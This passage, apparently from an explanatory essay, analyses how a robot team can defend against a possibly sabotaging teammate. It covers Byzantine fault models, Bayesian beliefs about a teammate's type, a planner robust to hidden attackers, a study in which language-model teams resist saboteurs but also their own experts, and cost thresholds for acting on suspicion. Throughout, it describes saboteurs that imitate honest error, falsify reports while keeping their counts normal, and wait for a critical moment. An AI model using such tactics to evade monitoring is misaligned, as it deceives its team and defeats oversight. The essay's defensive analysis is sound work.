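D could do something similar by reporting the usual number of blocked aisles but naming the wrong ones. If B only counts how often D says "blocked", the record will look normal. The 0.16 limit applies to this harm only if B drives down some of the aisles or counts the parcels that arrive on time.

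Khazraei and Pajic prove a more extreme version for physical machines. Some machines, including certain aircraft, are unstable unless a controller keeps correcting them. An attacker that can falsify every sensor on such a machine can push it arbitrarily far from safety while the readings stay almost normal. The proof would no longer apply if the machine had one sensor the attacker couldn't falsify, so adding one may help the team more than a better test on the existing data. The fault-mimicking attacks on D's scanner also called for evidence that D does not control.

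### Defending without a diagnosis

Many engineers would object that B is asking the wrong question, because a team that can do its job whatever one member does doesn't need to find out why that member misbehaves.

This is the idea behind the Byzantine fault model, named after a puzzle by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) describes a Byzantine teammate as one that keeps acting and appears to work. It may have malfunctioned, an attacker may have taken it over, or it may be departing from the plan on purpose. Since the model allows any misbehaviour, a defence that works against the worst of it also works against an honest fault such as a dusty scanner.

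In a simple example of voting, B, C and D have all passed aisle 7, and the team believes the majority. B and C are each right 90% of the time, and all errors are independent.

| D's behaviour | Chance that the majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| Competent, right 90% of the time | 97% |
| Guesses | 90% |
| Always lies | 81% |
| Removed, with a coin toss if B and C disagree | 90% |

The team is right at least 81% of the time whatever is wrong with D. It can rely on that figure without knowing anything about D's beliefs, goals or scanner.

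The table also shows that removing a liar raises accuracy by 9 percentage points, removing a guesser changes nothing, and removing a competent robot lowers it by 7. Whether to exclude D from the vote depends on how often D is wrong. Diagnosing its motive matters more for later questions, such as whether to send D to a technician and whether to expect it to get worse.

### Beliefs about a teammate's type

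In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) try to keep the worst-case protection without treating every teammate as an enemy. Each agent has a hidden type, cooperative or Byzantine, fixed at the start of an episode. If the agent is Byzantine, another policy replaces its actions. The Byzantine type covers both random actions from a hardware fault and hostile actions by an attacker.

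Earlier methods accounted for Byzantine teammates using only a general expectation of how common they are. Li and colleagues let each agent update its belief about the others during play using Bayes' rule, so it can cooperate with the teammates it trusts and protect itself from the one it doesn't. The agent can't calculate the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule requires, because it doesn't know the others' policies. They therefore train a neural network to estimate the belief, using practice games in which the researchers know every agent's type.

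They tested this on a small matrix game, a food-gathering game and battles in the video game StarCraft II. The threats included a trained adversary, an agent acting at random and an agent with corrupted observations. On average across the threats, their method scored about 6% higher than the alternatives in the first two games and 25% higher in StarCraft.

One StarCraft battle shows why the belief is useful. When agents were trained with the earlier approach, a Byzantine agent moved forward, and two half-healthy teammates mistook this for help and retreated. This left a badly wounded ally exposed, and the enemy destroyed it. With the new method, healthy agents moved forward to shield the wounded ones.

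Li and colleagues also claim that the belief converges on the true type as time goes to infinity, and conclude from this that their agents eventually do at least as well as agents that never update. The first claim holds only if the two types behave differently, a condition their proof sketch does not state. If a Byzantine D does exactly what a cooperative robot would do, the likelihood ratio is 1 at every step and the belief never changes.

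Their conclusion about performance can still hold despite this. A teammate that acts like a cooperative one in every respect does no harm, so the team loses nothing by failing to identify it as long as it keeps acting that way. A worst-case adversary will also usually behave differently from a cooperative agent, since otherwise it would achieve nothing.

A saboteur is harder to identify when its behaviour differs only slightly from honest error. At a divergence of 0.0005 per step, B would need about 5,900 reports on average to go from 50% to 95% confidence that D is a saboteur. In Li and colleagues' model, most episodes will end long before then, and the types may change in the next one. A result that holds only in the infinite limit is therefore of little use to a team that has to deliver parcels the same afternoon.

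Even if B's belief converged on the right answer, B would learn only that D is Byzantine, a category that includes both attackers and broken controllers. Li and colleagues designed it that way, which seems sensible for choosing the next move in a battle, but the belief would be a poor basis for accusing D of sabotage.

### A learner that never finds the culprit

Sun and Wang's August 2026 paper does not try to identify the saboteurs. In its model, a central planner announces what every agent should do. An unknown group of compromised agents sees the plan and may replace its own part of it. The planner observes the state of the world, its own plan and the reward, but not who changed what.

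The planner's aim is to find the plan with the best *guaranteed* return, meaning the return it would get if the compromised agents did their worst. Sun and Wang measure how far a plan falls short of this with a sum of two gaps:

- the return gap, which is the best guaranteed return minus the return the team actually got
- the response gap, which is the return the team actually got minus the worst that the saboteurs could have forced on the same plan

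They prove that their learner keeps the first gap small. The guaranteed upper bound on the average gap per episode shrinks roughly tenfold when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold. The learner does this without working out which agents are compromised or what they did.

No learner can control the second gap from this record alone. In the warehouse, the team can send urgent parcels through the north door or the south door. D can ruin only one of these plans, and so far it has let both succeed. The record contains only successes whichever door is vulnerable, so the planner can only guess. In at least one of the two cases, the planner will choose the vulnerable door at least half the time for as long as D lets both plans succeed.

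I find this result more worrying for teams than the limit on detection. A saboteur that is doing no harm can't be detected, and its good behaviour also hides how much damage it could do. The planner needs to find that out some other way, for instance by inspecting the doors or running a drill.

The theory's one practical lesson is that keeping the plan secret can help. If D can block either door and learns the plan before acting, it always blocks the door the team chose, but it does so only half the time if the team tosses a coin and D has to commit before learning the result. Sun and Wang prove that random plans can be essential when the attackers don't see the plan, but an attacker that sees it removes that advantage. Secrecy can also hinder honest teammates, who may need to know the plan.

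The learner is far from ready for use in a real warehouse. It requires a planning step that nobody has shown how to compute efficiently, and the constants in its guarantee are enormous. With ten states, ten steps per episode and 16 possible joint actions, the stated limit improves on the trivial one only after about 360 billion episodes. The method may do far better than its guarantee, but the paper's main text includes no experiment that would show whether it does.

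### The price of dilution

A robust team has to limit how much any one member can change the result. This also limits the members who know best.

A group might average its members' opinions to rank 15 items by importance. One item belongs in 1st place, but most members would put it 9th.

| Team | Average with one expert, who puts it 1st | Average with one saboteur, who puts it 15th |
| --- | --- | --- |
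| 4 members | 7 | 10.5 |
| 8 members | 8 | 9.75 |

Doubling the team halves the saboteur's influence, from 1.5 places to 0.75. It also halves the expert's, from 2 places to 1.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found something similar in teams of language models. The teams that had resisted a saboteur in survival exercises also resisted their own experts. In one exercise, Lost at Sea, one member of each four-agent team received the official ranking and the reasons for it. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 56% higher than the expert's would have been alone. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, as the error was then 59% higher. It did help a little in an exercise about choosing a student president, where the excess error fell from 99% to 74%.

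The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their experts because members sought compromise instead of deferring. In a moon-landing exercise, an expert explained that a heating unit would be of little use because the crew was on the sunlit side and had heated suits. A teammate called these points valid, then proposed a compromise ranking for the heater. Teams fell further short the more often non-experts suggested such compromises, and did better when members deferred to the expert. The shortfall also grew as the researchers increased team size from two to four to eight.

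It is still a hypothesis that dilution explains both results. The researchers tested saboteurs in teams without an expert and used two small, older models for these exercises. They did not test a team that has learned to defer to experts and then meets a saboteur posing as one, which is the case that matters most here.

The paper's headline figure, a shortfall of 6% to 41% on standard question sets, compares real teams with an ideal team that always picked a member with the right answer. On the hardest set, the ideal team scored 47.5%, the real team 28% and the best single model 29%. The real team did almost as well as its best member, but missed the gain that a perfect judge of its members could have made.

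A team can reduce the harm by giving more weight to members whose past answers have proved right. But a saboteur can gain that weight by helping at first, so the team would still need random checks, even on trusted members.

### When suspicion is enough to act

At some point, B has to decide what to do about D without knowing the cause. The decision depends on the probability of sabotage, *p*, and on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a false accusation does 10 units of harm and a missed saboteur does 100.

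- Removing D has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 10.
- Leaving D alone has an expected cost of *p* × 100.

Removing D is cheaper when 100*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

B should therefore act while D is still very probably innocent. But a single flag from the anomaly detector is not enough, because the probability of sabotage is then only 6%, and the average loss would be 9.4 from removing D and 6 from leaving it alone. If flags are independent given their cause, a third in a row would raise the probability to just under 10%, barely over the threshold.

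B also has options between these two. Suppose it can have a second robot check D's reports. Checking results in a loss of 2 if D is innocent and reduces the total loss from 100 to 20 if D is a saboteur.

| Probability of sabotage | Cheapest response |
| --- | --- |
| Below 2.4% | Leave D alone |
| 2.4% to 29% | Check D's reports |
| Above 29% | Remove D |

At 6%, checking leads to an average loss of about 3.1, half the loss from doing nothing. Checking is also fairer to a robot that is probably just dusty, and it gives the team new evidence about the cause.

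The threshold depends on how much harm a missed saboteur can do. If the team's whole return is worth 100, a saboteur that stays within the 0.16 limit can do at most 16 more harm than the flawed robot it imitates. If B can only remove D or do nothing, it should then wait until the probability reaches 10 / (10 + 16), or about 38%. But that holds only while D keeps up the imitation. If D could drop it on the day of an urgent delivery and destroy the whole return, the team still loses 100 by missing a saboteur, and B should act at 9%.
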